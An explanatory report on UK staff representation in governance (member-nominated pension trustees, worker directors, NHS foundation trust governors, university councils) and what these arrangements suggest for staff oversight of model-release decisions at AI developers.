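# Staff votes in governance: what UK trustee and board elections suggest for safety oversight at AI developers

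## What does it mean for staff to have a vote in governance?

Governance is how an organisation makes its most important decisions and holds the people who make them to account. In most British companies, shareholders choose the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and employees have no formal part. The UK has a few exceptions. Members of many workplace pension schemes have a say in choosing at least a third of the trustees. Employees of some schools, universities and hospital trusts choose staff governors, who sit on the governing body or council. A small number of companies have a worker director, an employee who sits on the board as a full director and may be either elected by colleagues or appointed by the company.

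These arrangements are relevant to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Some have a safety committee, a group of directors or managers that reviews the risks. Staff see the models before the public does, and some understand them better than any director could. Would decisions about dangerous systems improve if employees could elect someone to take part in them?

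### What boards, trusts and committees decide

A company's board sets its purpose and strategy, hires and fires its top executives, and answers for what they do. Under the Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), written for listed companies, the board also decides how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. Releasing a powerful AI model is a decision about how much risk to accept, even if the board leaves it to executives. Shareholders appoint the directors, usually after a committee of existing directors has picked the candidates, and the Code recommends that shareholders vote on every director again each year.

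In a trust, trustees legally own property but must use it for the benefit of other people, the beneficiaries. According to The Pensions Regulator's *Roles and responsibilities*, the trustees of a pension scheme usually decide how to invest the money and whether to amend the scheme's rules, and sometimes decide who receives a dependant's pension. The employer or the existing trustees normally appoint any trustees the members do not nominate, according to the business guide *Running a pension scheme*.

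A committee is a smaller group that takes on part of a board's work. ICSA's *Introduction to committees*, from a handbook for company secretaries, describes how a board delegates authority to a committee under written terms of reference. The board normally picks the members and can rewrite the terms, so a seat on a committee carries only the power those terms give it. A safety committee might be able to stop a release, or it might only write advice that executives can ignore.

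### The ladder of staff influence

Staff can have influence without having a vote. The usual forms make a rough ladder:

1. Being informed. A company opens its accounts to a works council, a body that employees elect to deal with management inside the firm, and explains why a plant is losing money.
2. Being consulted. Managers must ask before they decide, though the decision stays with them. A works council might ask for more storage racks in a factory's press shop and a foreman to train new workers.
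3. Bargaining. A union negotiates a pay rise, and its members may strike if the talks fail.
4. Holding a minority of seats. FirstGroup, a British bus and rail company, has had an employee director since 1989, as the TUC's *All Aboard* records. (The TUC, or Trades Union Congress, is the federation of British unions.) That director can speak and vote on everything, and lose every vote.
5. Holding a veto. A German works council must agree before managers change working hours. If the two sides cannot agree, they go to arbitration.

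Staff rights that fall short of a vote are worth more than they look. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, modelled what each right does inside a firm, including the right to information. Managers gain from claiming that times are hard whether or not they are, so workers learn to ignore the claim, and a firm that really is failing cannot get the concessions that would save it. A works council that has seen the accounts can make the bad news believable. Firms will not volunteer enough of this information, because if they open their books only in bad years, workers can infer that all the other years are good.

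Consultation helps when each side knows something relevant that the other does not, but it takes time. Freeman and Lazear compared it to a huddle in American football, where players use up seconds talking and get fewer attempts. Suppose a firm that consults gets one attempt at a problem instead of two. If consultation raises the chance of success on a single attempt from 29% to 50%, one attempt with it is very slightly more likely to succeed than two without it. In this model, delay is only harmful. That assumption is reasonable for a factory losing orders but much less so for a safety review, where a few more weeks of testing may be the right outcome.

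The ladder ranks staff's formal share in a decision, not their actual power. A union that can stop production may influence a board more than a lone worker director can, and a veto may cover only something as minor as holiday dates. Even under codetermination, the system in which employees elect part of a company's board, shareholders can keep the final say. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but the chair comes from the shareholders' side and breaks ties. The TUC's *Workers on Board*, which argued for British worker directors, acknowledged this limit: "Having a voice does not mean having a veto."

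### Why an elected director is not a delegate

UK law treats directors and trustees as representatives, who use their own judgment, rather than as delegates, who vote as their electorate instructs. This applies however they were chosen.

The reason is fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally for the company or the beneficiaries, and not for whoever elected you. Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to exercise independent judgment. The government's explanatory notes to the Act add that directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others unless the company's constitution authorises it. An agreement the company has properly made can also restrict their discretion. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they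 must "have regard" to other matters, including employees, the community and the environment.

Courts have mostly worked out the details in disputes over directors nominated by a particular shareholder. In *Hawkes v Cuddy*, a Court of Appeal case reported by the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009), the judge held that nomination by itself creates no duty to the nominator. The director may take the nominator's interests into account, provided the director genuinely thinks the decision is best for the company. An earlier High Court ruling, summarised by Corporate Law and Governance (2008), held that a nominee owes the same duties as any other director, and owes them to the company alone. These cases were not about staff elections, but the duty comes with the office, so it should bind a director chosen by employees in the same way.

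The best-known test involved the mineworkers' pension fund. In the early 1980s, five of its ten trustees were union appointees, including Arthur Scargill, leader of the National Union of Mineworkers. According to The Pensions Regulator's *Case example* (2012), the union trustees refused to sign an investment policy unless it banned investment in oil and gas, which competed with coal. A ban might well have helped working miners, but the fund also had to pay people who had already retired, and they needed good returns more than they needed a healthy coal industry. The judge ruled against the union trustees, so they could not vote as delegates even though they held half the seats and had a clear view of what their members wanted.

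There is also a practical case for the rule. The TUC (2016) pointed out that employees disagree, so there is often no single staff view for a director to represent. Nobody can know beforehand exactly what a meeting will decide, and a director with fixed instructions cannot respond to a good argument. The TUC compared these directors to parent governors in schools, who are elected by other parents and bring a parent's view to the governing body but do not speak for every parent.

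Staff's only real power over a representative they have elected is to choose someone else at the next election. Until then, they may not learn how their representative voted. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that worker directors can find it harder than other directors to handle confidentiality and conflicts of interest, although their legal duties are the same.

Lord Briggs's judgment for the UK Supreme Court in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others v Costa* (2026), given in July 2026, bears on what a representative can do after losing an argument. Francesco Costa chaired the board of a company that had agreed with its shareholders to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. He thought a later sale would bring in more money, so he stalled and misled his fellow directors about what he was doing. The pandemic then destroyed the chance of a good sale. The court found that Costa had breached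 his duty, even though he sincerely believed he was helping the company, because a director who disagrees must put that view to colleagues and "cannot go it alone".

Under UK law, a worker director at an AI developer who thought a model too dangerous to release would have a duty to tell the board. They could vote against the release and, if the company followed the FRC's Code, have an unresolved concern recorded in the minutes. If they lost the vote and then secretly obstructed the release, they would almost certainly breach their duties.

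Fiduciary duty also limits how far anyone on the board can put the public first. It stops a worker director from using the seat to win higher pay, which reassures shareholders. It also requires directors to promote the company's success, but only to "have regard" to the community. The interests of the company and the community often align, since a disaster is bad for business and section 172 also lists long-term consequences and reputation. They conflict when a company can profit from a risk that other people carry.

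### Three reasons for giving staff votes

People who favour staff votes tend to offer several arguments at once. It helps to separate them, because each one, taken alone, would justify a different kind of institution.

One argument for giving staff a vote is that they bear the risk. Shareholders can spread their money over hundreds of companies, as the TUC argued in *Workers on Board*, while most workers depend on one employer. This argument rests on the old democratic principle that what touches all should be decided by all, which Kenworthy, in *Employee voice*, takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer. A designer who started from this principle would give a vote to everyone exposed to the risk, including agency workers and overseas staff, and would set the staff's share of seats in proportion to their share of the risk. The elected person's expertise would hardly matter. But the principle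 also gives a claim to people living downwind of a chemical plant and to anyone whom a dangerous AI model could hurt, so it supports seats for the public at least as strongly as seats for staff.

Staff also bring knowledge of how the work is really done, which directors who visit a few times a year lack. Freeman and Lazear described a company that told its works council how much money it had to save to keep an engineering facility open. The workers devised a plan, and schemes that managers had thought infeasible turned out to work.

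If the purpose is to draw on staff knowledge, the representative should be close to the work in question, and strong information and consultation rights may provide most of that knowledge without any vote. Elections may also not be the best way to choose representatives. Freeman and Lazear worried that people with minority views, or people who dislike their jobs, would be most likely to stand, and they considered picking council members at random, like a jury. A larger council helps less than one might expect when staff are closely divided. If 60% of staff hold a view, a single randomly chosen member will disagree with the majority 40% of the time, and most members of a randomly chosen council of five will do so 32% of the time. With an 80% majority, those figures fall to 20% and about 6%. One advantage of elections is that members have to face their colleagues again, so they have more reason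 to find out what those colleagues think.

Freeman and Lazear concluded that workers share more information when they have some control over what the firm does with it. A worker who has found a quicker way to do a job, for example, will keep quiet if speaking up is likely to lower the rate of pay per piece.

The last argument is that staff can check managers. The TUC cites interviews at 13 European companies. In one case, worker representatives saw the dangers of a merger strategy and joined some of the shareholders' directors to defeat it. For a representative to act as a check, independence would matter most. Managers should have no hand in choosing the representative and no easy way to punish or remove them. Pension law, for example, lets the other trustees remove a member-nominated trustee only if all of them agree. The representative would also need access to documents that managers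 would rather not show, and some power to delay a decision or take it to a higher body. The TUC wanted at least two worker directors on any board, because one person finds it hard to challenge a dominant group.

Employees look weakest on formal tests of independence. Under the FRC's Code, having worked for the company in the past five years, or taking part in its share option scheme, counts against a director's independence. The TUC suggested a narrower test, which requires independence from management but not from the company. Employees don't fully meet that test either, because managers decide who gets promoted and whose project gets funded. They can therefore act as a check on managers only if something protects them from that power.

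### When the risk falls on outsiders

Most research on staff representation asks whether it is good for the firm, for its workers, or for both. Freeman and Lazear's central model shows what that leaves out. Let $x$ be the amount of power that staff hold, $R(x)$ the total gain that the firm and its workers make together, and $\tau(x)$ the workers' share of it. As $x$ grows, $R$ first rises, because decisions improve, and then falls, because managers lose control. The share $\tau$ rises throughout. Owners keep $(1-\tau)R$, and the level of power that suits them best satisfies

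$$R' = \frac{\tau' R}{1-\tau}.$$

The right-hand side is positive, so owners stop while $R$ is still rising and grant staff less power than would maximise the joint gain. Workers want to maximise $\tau R$, and by the same reasoning they would choose more than that amount. The best level lies in between, and Freeman and Lazear concluded that firms would not choose it voluntarily.

$R$ leaves out people outside the company. Let $H(x)$ be the expected harm to them. Once this harm is counted, the best level of staff power for everyone satisfies $R' = H'$. If giving staff more power reduces the harm, $H'$ is negative, and staff should have more power than would be best for the firm and its workers together. If it increases the harm, perhaps because staff own shares that would gain from an early release, they should have less. The case for elected staff seats at AI developers therefore depends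 largely on the sign of $H'$, which theory alone does not settle.

The TUC's *Workers on Board* cites a Danish study which found that employee representatives were more likely than shareholder representatives to consider the environment and the local community. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The TUC was campaigning for worker directors when it chose the example, and representatives can consider an interest without changing a decision. Employees also often live near where they work, so they may have been considering their own community. The people a dangerous AI model could harm may live on a different continent from the staff who built it.

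## How do members choose pension trustees, and does it work?

A workplace pension scheme holds money that its members may not need for decades, and British employers used to be free to choose every trustee who looked after it. The danger of this became clear after Robert Maxwell, the owner of the Mirror newspapers, died in 1991 and was found to have stolen hundreds of millions of pounds from his employees' pension schemes.

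A government white paper in the 1970s recommended that members elect at least half of the trustees. After the Maxwell scandal, a committee under the law professor Roy Goode reviewed pension law, and the Goode Report (1993) returned to the case for member representation. The committee thought trusts were a sound way to protect a pension promise, but it objected that employers wrote the trust documents and nominated all the trustees, even in schemes where members bore all the risk. Members earn their pensions through work and contributions, so in a real sense the scheme is theirs. The committee also warned that even honest trustees appointed by an employer can give way to its wishes without noticing. It saw no substitute for "the discipline of another voice in the decision-making process".

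That warning is a better argument for member trustees than the thefts are. A thief who hides transfers from the other trustees can probably hide them from a member's nominee too. But a finance director who sits as a trustee may give the company the benefit of the doubt on many small questions, and a fellow trustee who expects to live on the pension has a reason to question those decisions. Executives who review the risks of their own company's products are in much the same position as the finance director.

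In the Pensions Act 1995, Parliament first required one-third of a pension scheme's trustees to be member-nominated, but an employer could opt out by proposing its own arrangements and getting members to approve them. Most schemes opted out, according to *Implementing the new member-nominated trustee requirements*, a 2006 briefing by the law firm CMS. The government felt that some of them were ignoring the spirit of the law. The Pensions Act 2004 abolished the opt-out, and the last remaining opt-outs ended in October 2007.

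### Who nominates and who selects

Under the current rules, in sections 241 to 243 of the *Pensions Act 2004*, trustees must arrange for at least a third of their number to be member-nominated and then carry out those arrangements. A trustee who has not taken all reasonable steps to do so can face a civil penalty.

The process has two stages, nomination and selection. All active members, who are still building up a pension, and all pensioner members, who already draw one, must be able to take part in nominations. An organisation that adequately represents them, such as a union, can take part on their behalf.

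The Act gives no such right to deferred members, who have left the employer but have not started to draw their pension, though trustees may include them. One reason, according to The Pensions Regulator's *TPR’s policy relating to member nominated trustees* (2025), is that deferred members may work for a direct competitor, and trustees often see market-sensitive information. An AI developer whose former staff had joined a rival would have the same reason to deny them a vote.

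The law requires selection to involve "some or all of the members" but does not require a ballot, which leaves trustees a great deal of freedom. According to CMS, the regulator's first code of practice suggested methods including a ballot, a selection panel, a representative committee, a trade union and even the existing trustees, as long as some scheme members took part. If there are no more nominees than vacancies, the scheme can treat the nominees as selected, so a member-nominated trustee can take office without a vote.

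The employer has two controls over the process. It can insist on approving any candidate who is not a member of the scheme, but it has no such veto over members. It must also agree before the trustees' arrangements can provide for more member-nominated trustees than the legal minimum.

For deadlines, the Act refers only to "reasonable" periods. The Pensions Regulator's *Arrangements for member-nominated trustee appointments* (2024), part of the code in force since March 2024, puts numbers on them:

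- A new scheme should have its arrangements in place within six months.
- Trustees should complete nomination and selection within six months of a vacancy.
- If too few people come forward, trustees must try again, and should wait no more than three years. A large change in membership, such as mass redundancies, calls for an earlier attempt.
- Trustees should review the arrangements at least every five years, or every three in larger schemes.

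Under the code, members should also learn before they nominate anyone how many seats are vacant, what the job involves, what training a new trustee will get and how selection will work. The process must be fair to all members but need not be identical for every group. Trustees can divide the membership into constituencies, for example by site. CMS quotes the earlier code's example of an unfair arrangement, in which a constituency of 100 members gets two trustees and a constituency of 10,000 gets one.

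Member-nominated trustees have the same functions as other trustees, who cannot exclude them from any task just because members nominated them. Removing one requires the agreement of all the other trustees, which protects member-nominated trustees well on a large board but poorly on a small one. On a board of ten, at least three other member-nominated trustees would have to agree. On a board of three, the law requires only one member-nominated trustee, and the other two trustees may both be the employer's appointees.

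Many schemes have a company as their trustee, and section 242 applies nearly identical rules to that company's directors. If one company is trustee of several schemes, the Act treats them as a single scheme for this purpose unless the company chooses otherwise, so members of a small scheme may be part of a much larger electorate.

The requirement to have member-nominated trustees has important exemptions. A scheme is exempt if every member is a trustee and nobody else is, which is fairly harmless. A scheme is also exempt if all its trustees are independent, so an employer's scheme whose only trustee is an independent professional needs no member-nominated trustees.

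### Counting to a third

For a board of $n$ trustees, the minimum number of member-nominated trustees is a third of $n$, rounded up:

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{n}{3} \right\rceil$$

A board of ten trustees needs four member-nominated trustees, because three would be only 30%, below the one-third minimum. Rounding up has the largest effect on small boards. A board of four needs two, which is half. On a board of ten that decides by simple majority, the other six can still win every vote if they vote together.

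Ministers can make regulations that modify the rules for particular cases. The government's explanatory notes, *Requirements for member-nominated trustees and directors*, give the example of leaving independent trustees out of the count. A board of ten with one independent trustee would then need only three member-nominated trustees.

Section 243 also lets the Secretary of State raise the minimum from one-third to one-half by order, without a new Act. Alan Johnson, then Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, announced this power to the unions in 2004. The TUC's *The member voice in pensions governance* records that Labour expected progress towards half in its 2005 manifesto, and that another minister, James Purnell, repeated the commitment in June 2008. No government has used the power. If one did, a board of nine would go from three member-nominated trustees to five, and members' nominees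 would hold a majority on every board with an odd number of seats. An employer could avoid that by keeping the number of seats even.

### Did schemes comply?

Just after the opt-outs ended, the TUC commissioned the most detailed survey of how the rule worked in practice, published in *Member Nominated Trustees and Member Nominated Directors* (2008). IQ Research collected 189 responses in May and June 2008 from pension managers, administrators, trustees and others at schemes with at least 1,000 members.

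Compliance was high. Judging by who sat on each board, 86% of schemes met the one-third requirement, and 82% of schemes were reported to have met it before it came into force. Only seven respondents, or 4%, said that their scheme fell short, about 10 percentage points below the share that appeared to do so from board membership. Miscalculation may explain some of this gap, since only two-thirds of respondents knew that a board of ten needs four member-nominated trustees.

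The survey also suggests that members will stand, although employers and advisers often said they would not. Only 22 schemes reported any difficulty recruiting, and only 11 of those said too few members had put themselves forward. Slightly more schemes had a vacancy for an employer's nominee (13) than for a member's (12). Almost a quarter already had boards that were half member-nominated, though hardly any said their own rules required it.

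Most respondents (85%) agreed that a minimum number was positive. Fewer supported raising it to half, with 47% in favour and 30% against.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. The TUC wanted more member-nominated trustees, and it recruited part of the sample through its own network of trustees. The response rate among schemes the researchers contacted was 30%, and schemes proud of their arrangements may have been more likely to respond. The sample included no small schemes, where recruitment is probably hardest. The survey is also 18 years old. It is good evidence that large schemes could fill the seats, but approval of a rule doesn't show that the rule led trustees to make better decisions.

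### Independence and competence

The best-known statistical study of whose interests trustees serve, João Cocco and Paolo Volpin's *Corporate Governance of Pension Plans* (2007), examines trustees from the employer's side, namely those who were also executive directors of the sponsoring company. It covers British defined benefit schemes, in which the employer promises a set pension and has to make up any shortfall. Among companies with heavy debts, schemes with a higher proportion of these insiders as trustees put more of their money into shares and received lower contributions.

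Both choices suit shareholders. If risky investments do well, the company has less to pay in, but if they do badly and an indebted company fails, members may bear part of the loss. The finding is a correlation, and companies that put executives on the trustee board may differ in other ways. It also does not prove that a member's nominee would have stopped either choice. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the Goode committee was right about employers' appointees. Who held the seats apparently mattered even though trustees had a fiduciary duty to the members.

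Independence is little use if a trustee cannot follow the discussion. The 2004 Act requires all trustees, whoever nominated them, to know their scheme's governing documents and to understand the law on pensions and trusts and the principles of funding and investment. According to the Department for Work and Pensions consultation *Trust-based pension schemes* (2025), trustees can meet this duty through the regulator's online training, but some do not.

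The consultation's figures on competence come mostly from surveys for the regulator, and they suggest that lay trustees are less competent than professional ones. Professional trustees do the job for a living, while lay trustees are usually unpaid volunteers with some connection to the employer or the members. In defined contribution schemes, a member's pension depends on what goes into their pot and how the investments perform. Among these schemes, 93% of those with a professional trustee said their board had the knowledge to consider a diversified range of investments, compared with 43% of those without one.

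Size accounts for much of this. Professionals brought improvement in small schemes but made little difference in larger ones. The Pensions Regulator had already reported in *Future of trusteeship and governance* (2019) that trustees who were unable or unwilling to improve their schemes were found mainly in small and very small ones. Conway, in *'Significant' governance gaps remain between small and large pension schemes*, reports more recent research from the regulator showing that 27% of small defined contribution schemes had both an effective governance system and a completed risk assessment or governance review, against 94% of large ones. A scheme with 50 members usually can't pay for the advisers, training and secretariat that a large scheme can.

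A bigger problem with using these surveys as evidence against elections is that "lay trustee" covers the employer's appointees as well as the members' nominees. The surveys compare amateurs with professionals, so they can't show whether amateurs chosen by members do worse than amateurs chosen by managers. The schemes also assessed themselves, and a professional trustee may simply be better at writing a policy document.

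Evidence from Australia gives some support to independence as well as expertise. Many funds there divide their boards equally between employers' and employees' representatives. A study that DWP cites found better financial outcomes at industry funds with a higher proportion of independent directors, people with no material ties to the company. This counts slightly against employee seats, but it doesn't favour employers' representatives either, because company executives have stronger ties.

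Supporters also say that member-nominated trustees make boards more diverse. Survey data give this claim little support on age, sex and ethnicity. In the TUC's survey, 11% of trustees were women, 80% were at least 45 and 98% were white. A 2023 survey for the regulator found that professional trustees were somewhat more diverse than others. For instance, 29% of professionals were women, against 23% of non-professionals. Members' nominees can, however, add the perspective of someone who depends on the scheme and talks to others who do. DWP accepts that this perspective is worth having and says it can help a board communicate with members.

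Trustees need practical support to do the job well. People whom IQ Research interviewed for the TUC mentioned time pressure, training, and paid time off for preparation as well as meetings. The right to stand is less useful to members whose managers will not release them for the work. One woman had been unable to become a trustee because the hours clashed with childcare. Some interviewees suggested running workshops before nominations opened, so that members knew what they were volunteering for.

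### Ballots or panels?

The law allows either a vote or a selection panel, and schemes have argued about which is better. In a podcast debate by the trade publication Pensions Expert, David Brooks of the consultancy Broadstone argued for a selection panel. He said a popular candidate or a "rabble-rouser" might win a vote without being right for the role, and that trustees want some control over the mix of skills on their board. A board that has two accountants and nobody who understands administration can look for the missing skill, which thousands of members voting separately cannot easily do.

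Stephen Fallowell, a former member-nominated trustee of the Royal Bank of Scotland's pension fund, argued for electing trustees rather than having panels choose them. He thought panels tended to pick experts, who then agreed with one another. He said such experts were good at keeping the train running but less good at asking where it should go or how the passengers were. He also wanted trustees to have a personal stake in the scheme.

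A member chosen by a selection panel has the same pension at risk as one who wins an election, so a personal stake is not a reason to prefer elections. An election does change whom a candidate has to please. Someone who hopes a panel of existing trustees will give them a second term has a reason not to annoy the panel. This matters a lot if the seat is meant to challenge the board, and much less if it is meant to bring in knowledge.

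Interviewees in the TUC's research feared that if the minimum share of member-nominated trustees rose to half without tighter rules on selection, some employers would bypass the democratic process and put forward senior managers who belonged to the scheme. These managers would in effect be employer's trustees. The existing wording leaves room for this because senior managers are members too, although the regulator expects a fair and transparent process.

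Brooks suggested a compromise in which a panel of experts screens the candidates and members vote on those who pass. Screening would remove the plainly unsuitable, but it would also let the board exclude a capable critic before anyone voted. Members still have a real choice if the panel applies criteria published beforehand, such as willingness to complete the training, but they may not if it judges whether someone would "fit" the board. The case for screening is strongest where a mistake would be hard to correct and the necessary knowledge takes years to acquire. Most pension boards have paid advisers and several other trustees, so for them an open ballot followed by good training seems less risky.

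### Member-nominated trustees in 2026

There is no good count of how many schemes still have member-nominated trustees. DWP said in its consultation that the rule covers most trust-based schemes, but gave no figure for how many have these trustees. It proposed a private directory for the regulator that would identify which trustees are member-nominated.

A count of schemes would be misleading in any case, because savers are no longer spread evenly among them. Around 30 master trusts, large schemes that serve many unrelated employers, now account for more than 90% of memberships in the trust-based defined contribution market. At many commercial master trusts, the company that founded or funds the scheme appoints the trustees, who are mostly professionals. That company may also sell services to the scheme, so DWP asked whether the trustees can challenge it properly. The Goode committee had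 the same worry about trustees' ability to challenge employers.

The second change is the spread of professional trustees within ordinary schemes. According to industry research that DWP cites, 39% of schemes had one in 2021 and 53% did in 2025. Some employers have replaced the whole board with a professional firm acting as sole trustee. The proportion of schemes that do this has doubled since 2021, and about a fifth of defined benefit schemes now do.

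A sole trustee is cheaper and decides faster than a board, and some schemes struggle to find volunteers. About 40% of sole trustee appointments are at schemes with fewer than 100 members. The profession's voluntary code requires at least two people at the trustee firm to make decisions together, and the firm to stay independent of the employer. But members of several large schemes told a parliamentary committee that they had lost their say, and DWP reports concerns that employers are switching to sole trustees at short notice.

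A sole independent trustee has the same effect on member representation as the opt-out that Parliament abolished in 2004. It is easier to use in one respect, because an employer needed its members' approval for an alternative under the 1995 Act but does not need it for the independent trustee exemption. Anyone designing a right to staff seats should expect the exemptions to matter more over time, because organisations that find the seats inconvenient will look for a structure that does not require them.

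Government policy is likely to speed up the move towards large schemes. Under the Pension Schemes Act 2026, multi-employer defined contribution schemes will need £25 billion of assets by 2030, or to be on course to reach that amount by 2035. DWP's *Pension Schemes Act 2026 evaluation strategy* estimates that ten schemes have passed that mark. Professional Pensions' *TPR says DC consolidation could lead to diminished role for MNTs* (2026) reported in November that the regulator expects the change to dilute the voice of member-nominated trustees but believes appropriate governance can still protect members' interests.

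The Association of Member Nominated Trustees (AMNT) disagrees. It wants member representation to be compulsory and considers members' voices "almost silent" in newer kinds of scheme (Professional Pensions, *AMNT calls for mandatory member representation on scheme boards*, 2026). In October, Maggie Rodger of the AMNT argued that the one-third minimum should apply to every trust-based scheme, whatever its size or structure (Rodger, *AMNT*, 2026). The association has since decided to admit people other than member-nominated trustees, because it thought the member's voice was in danger of being drowned out (Professional Pensions, *AMNT opens membership beyond MNTs for the first time*, 2026).

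Ministers published their response to the consultation in November 2026. Actuarial Post's *DWP response on consultation on trustees and governance* lists plans to improve trustees' skills, deal with conflicts of interest, supervise master trusts more closely and set minimum standards for administrators. *Government to develop new competency framework to 'empower' trustees* (Stapleton, 2026) reports that the government will also work with the regulator and the industry on a new competency framework for trustees. Neither summary mentions extending the one-third rule. But *Pension Trustee's increased responsibility for DC pensions* (Tapper, 2026) quotes a commitment in the response to find "new ways" to keep members' needs central to trustees' decisions.

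One alternative to electing trustees is a member panel, which the trustees consult but which has no seat on the board. Nest, a scheme with hundreds of thousands of participating employers, already has one. In an election at a scheme that size, millions of members would have to choose between candidates they had never heard of, so a panel is attractive. But panel members cannot vote as trustees, and they lack the protection against removal that the 2004 Act gives member-nominated trustees.

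## Which UK public bodies give staff seats or votes, and what happened?

In parts of the British public sector, staff help choose who runs their workplace, much as pension scheme members help choose who looks after their money. The practice has a long history at universities, which are the UK's oldest corporations, as McGaughey (2017) notes in a history of voting rights in British workplaces. Academics at Oxford and Cambridge still vote on how their universities are governed. Hospitals and nationalised industries tried staff representation much later.

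Hospitals are the most useful of these cases for thinking about dangerous AI systems because their bad decisions mostly harm patients rather than staff. With a pension board, the members who chose some of the trustees may themselves lose money from a bad decision.

### The rules today

These are the main arrangements in force in December 2026:

| Body | Who votes | Staff seats | What the body decides |
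|---|---|---|---|
| NHS foundation trusts (England) | Permanent staff, and others with a contract or service of at least 12 months | At least three governors on the council | Appoints and removes the chair and non-executive directors; approves the choice of chief executive |
| Maintained schools (England) | Staff employed at the school | One elected staff governor, plus the head teacher by right | Appoints the head, approves the budget, sets the school's direction |
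| Scottish universities | All staff for two seats; unions nominate two more members | Four | Strategy, finances and the appointment of the principal |
| Oxford | Congregation: more than 5,000 academics and senior staff | Congregation elects part of the Council | Congregation itself can overrule the Council |
| Cambridge | Regent House: more than 7,000 academics and senior staff | 16 of about 25 Council members | Regent House itself votes on major changes |

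A maintained school is a state school that a local authority funds and oversees. Its governing body has at least seven members, and staff elect exactly one of them. The regulations also cap employees, including the head, at a third of the governing body. Pension rules, by contrast, set a third as the minimum share for scheme members. Schools probably have a cap because governors decide matters such as pay, in which staff have an obvious interest.

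Academies, which are state schools run by charitable trusts, must have places for elected parents but do not need a staff governor. Most English secondary schools are now academies. As with sole trustees in pensions, the right to a staff seat now covers fewer organisations because some have moved to a legal form to which it doesn't apply.

The Higher Education Governance (Scotland) Act 2016 gives university staff more say. They elect two members of the governing body, usually called the court, and trade unions nominate two others, one from the academic staff and one from the support staff. Staff, students and court members also elect the court's chair from candidates whom a committee has interviewed and found suitable. This is close to the compromise David Brooks suggested for pension trustees.

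Staff seats on the University of Dundee's court did not prevent a financial crisis that became public in late 2024. Pamela Gillies, who led an independent investigation, reported in June 2025 that senior managers had shown poor financial judgement and that governance had been weak. The four staff members may have been too few to change the court's behaviour, or they may have relied on the same poor financial reports as the other members.

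Oxford's staff have far more power than Dundee's. In 2006 the vice-chancellor, John Hood, wanted people from outside the university to hold a majority on its Council. Congregation rejected the plan by 730 votes to 456, as did a postal ballot, by 1,540 to 997. Many academics had respectable reasons for voting no, including academic freedom. But staff who have enough power to stop their managers can also keep out independent overseers, which should worry anyone who wants staff votes mainly to protect the public. Most junior support staff also have no vote in Congregation or its Cambridge equivalent.

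### How NHS staff influence a board at one remove

Foundation trusts run many of England's hospitals, along with mental health and ambulance services. Parliament created them in 2003 to be more independent than ordinary NHS trusts. A board of directors runs each trust, and a council of governors oversees the board. Staff have elected seats on the council but not on the board.

Schedule 7 of the *National Health Service Act 2006* sets up a chain between a nurse's vote and the people in charge:

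1. Staff elect at least three governors. A trust can divide staff into classes, such as doctors and nurses, and each class must then elect at least one.
2. The council appoints the chair and the other non-executive directors, who are the board members without a management job. It also sets their pay and can remove them.
3. The non-executive directors appoint the chief executive, but the council must approve their choice.
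4. The chair, the chief executive and the other non-executive directors appoint the remaining executives.

Staff are always a minority on the council of governors. Members of the public and patients must elect more than half the council, and a local authority must appoint at least one governor. On a council of 25, the public and patients would elect at least 13 governors and the local authority would appoint at least one, so staff could hold no more than 11 seats.

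Suppose this council has only the minimum three staff governors. To appoint a new chair, they would need the votes of ten of the other 22 governors if everyone attends and a simple majority decides. Removing a non-executive director requires three-quarters of the whole council, or 19 votes, so they would need the votes of 16 of the other 22. Staff governors can therefore decide a close vote on an appointment, but they can remove a director only if most of the public's representatives also vote for removal.

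The Act also prevents ordinary employees from becoming non-executive directors, because those directors must normally belong to the public or patients' constituency and employees may belong only to the staff constituency. There is an exception for people who work for the university at a teaching hospital. The board must include a doctor or dentist and a nurse or midwife, but they are executives appointed by other board members. A board can therefore have plenty of clinical knowledge but no member chosen by clinical staff.

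Governors have a right to receive the agenda before each board meeting and the minutes afterwards, and they can require directors to attend a council meeting and answer questions. Agendas and minutes help governors follow up a problem that someone has already raised, but they are much less useful for finding one that managers have kept off the agenda. Schedule 7 gives governors no general right to see the supporting papers.

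The legal duties of governors and directors are broader than those in company law, which puts shareholders first. Governors must represent the interests of the trust's members as a whole and of the public, so a staff governor who puts patients ahead of colleagues is acting within the role Parliament defined. Directors must promote the trust's success "so as to maximise the benefits" for the members as a whole and for the public.

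Governors serve for three years and can stand again. Elected governors must remain members of the trust, and staff governors' membership depends on working there, so a staff governor who resigns or is dismissed loses the seat. Employment law may protect a governor from unfair dismissal, but Schedule 7 doesn't protect governors against removal in the way that member-nominated trustees are protected.

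### The plan to abolish the councils

The government's Health Bill would end the requirement for foundation trusts to have councils of governors and remove all the governors' legal powers. The Secretary of State would appoint the trusts' boards, according to the Nuffield Trust (2026), a health think tank. According to *Navigating uncertainty around Councils of Governors* (2026), a guide from NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, some other powers were likely to disappear altogether, including the power to approve the appointment of a chief executive.

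Ministers gave their reasons in a fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026). They argued that the council is a "one-size-fits-all" model and that governors duplicate the work of NHS England, the national body that the Bill would also abolish. Their examples were holding non-executive directors to account and reviewing plans and large transactions. The duplication criticism is fair for some of what governors do, but not for the power that gives staff most of their influence, appointing the chairs of established foundation trusts, because nobody else currently does this. For appointments, ministers cited consistency with ordinary NHS trusts and better use of talent across the health service.

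MPs debated the change in committee on 30 June 2026 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 29*, 2026). Helen Morgan, a Liberal Democrat, warned that one minister would become responsible for appointing 143 chairs and about 1,000 other non-executive directors. Caroline Johnson, a Conservative, asked whether foundation trusts would be independent in name only, but conceded that some of the elections had attracted little interest.

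Peter Prinsley, a Labour MP, said governors had told him they were disappointed by how little influence they had, and he asked for examples of governors who had changed what a trust did. Gregory Stafford, the Conservative who was speaking at the time, offered none. He agreed that in many cases governors had too little power, but thought the government should give them more instead of abolishing them. The committee agreed to the clause without a formal vote.

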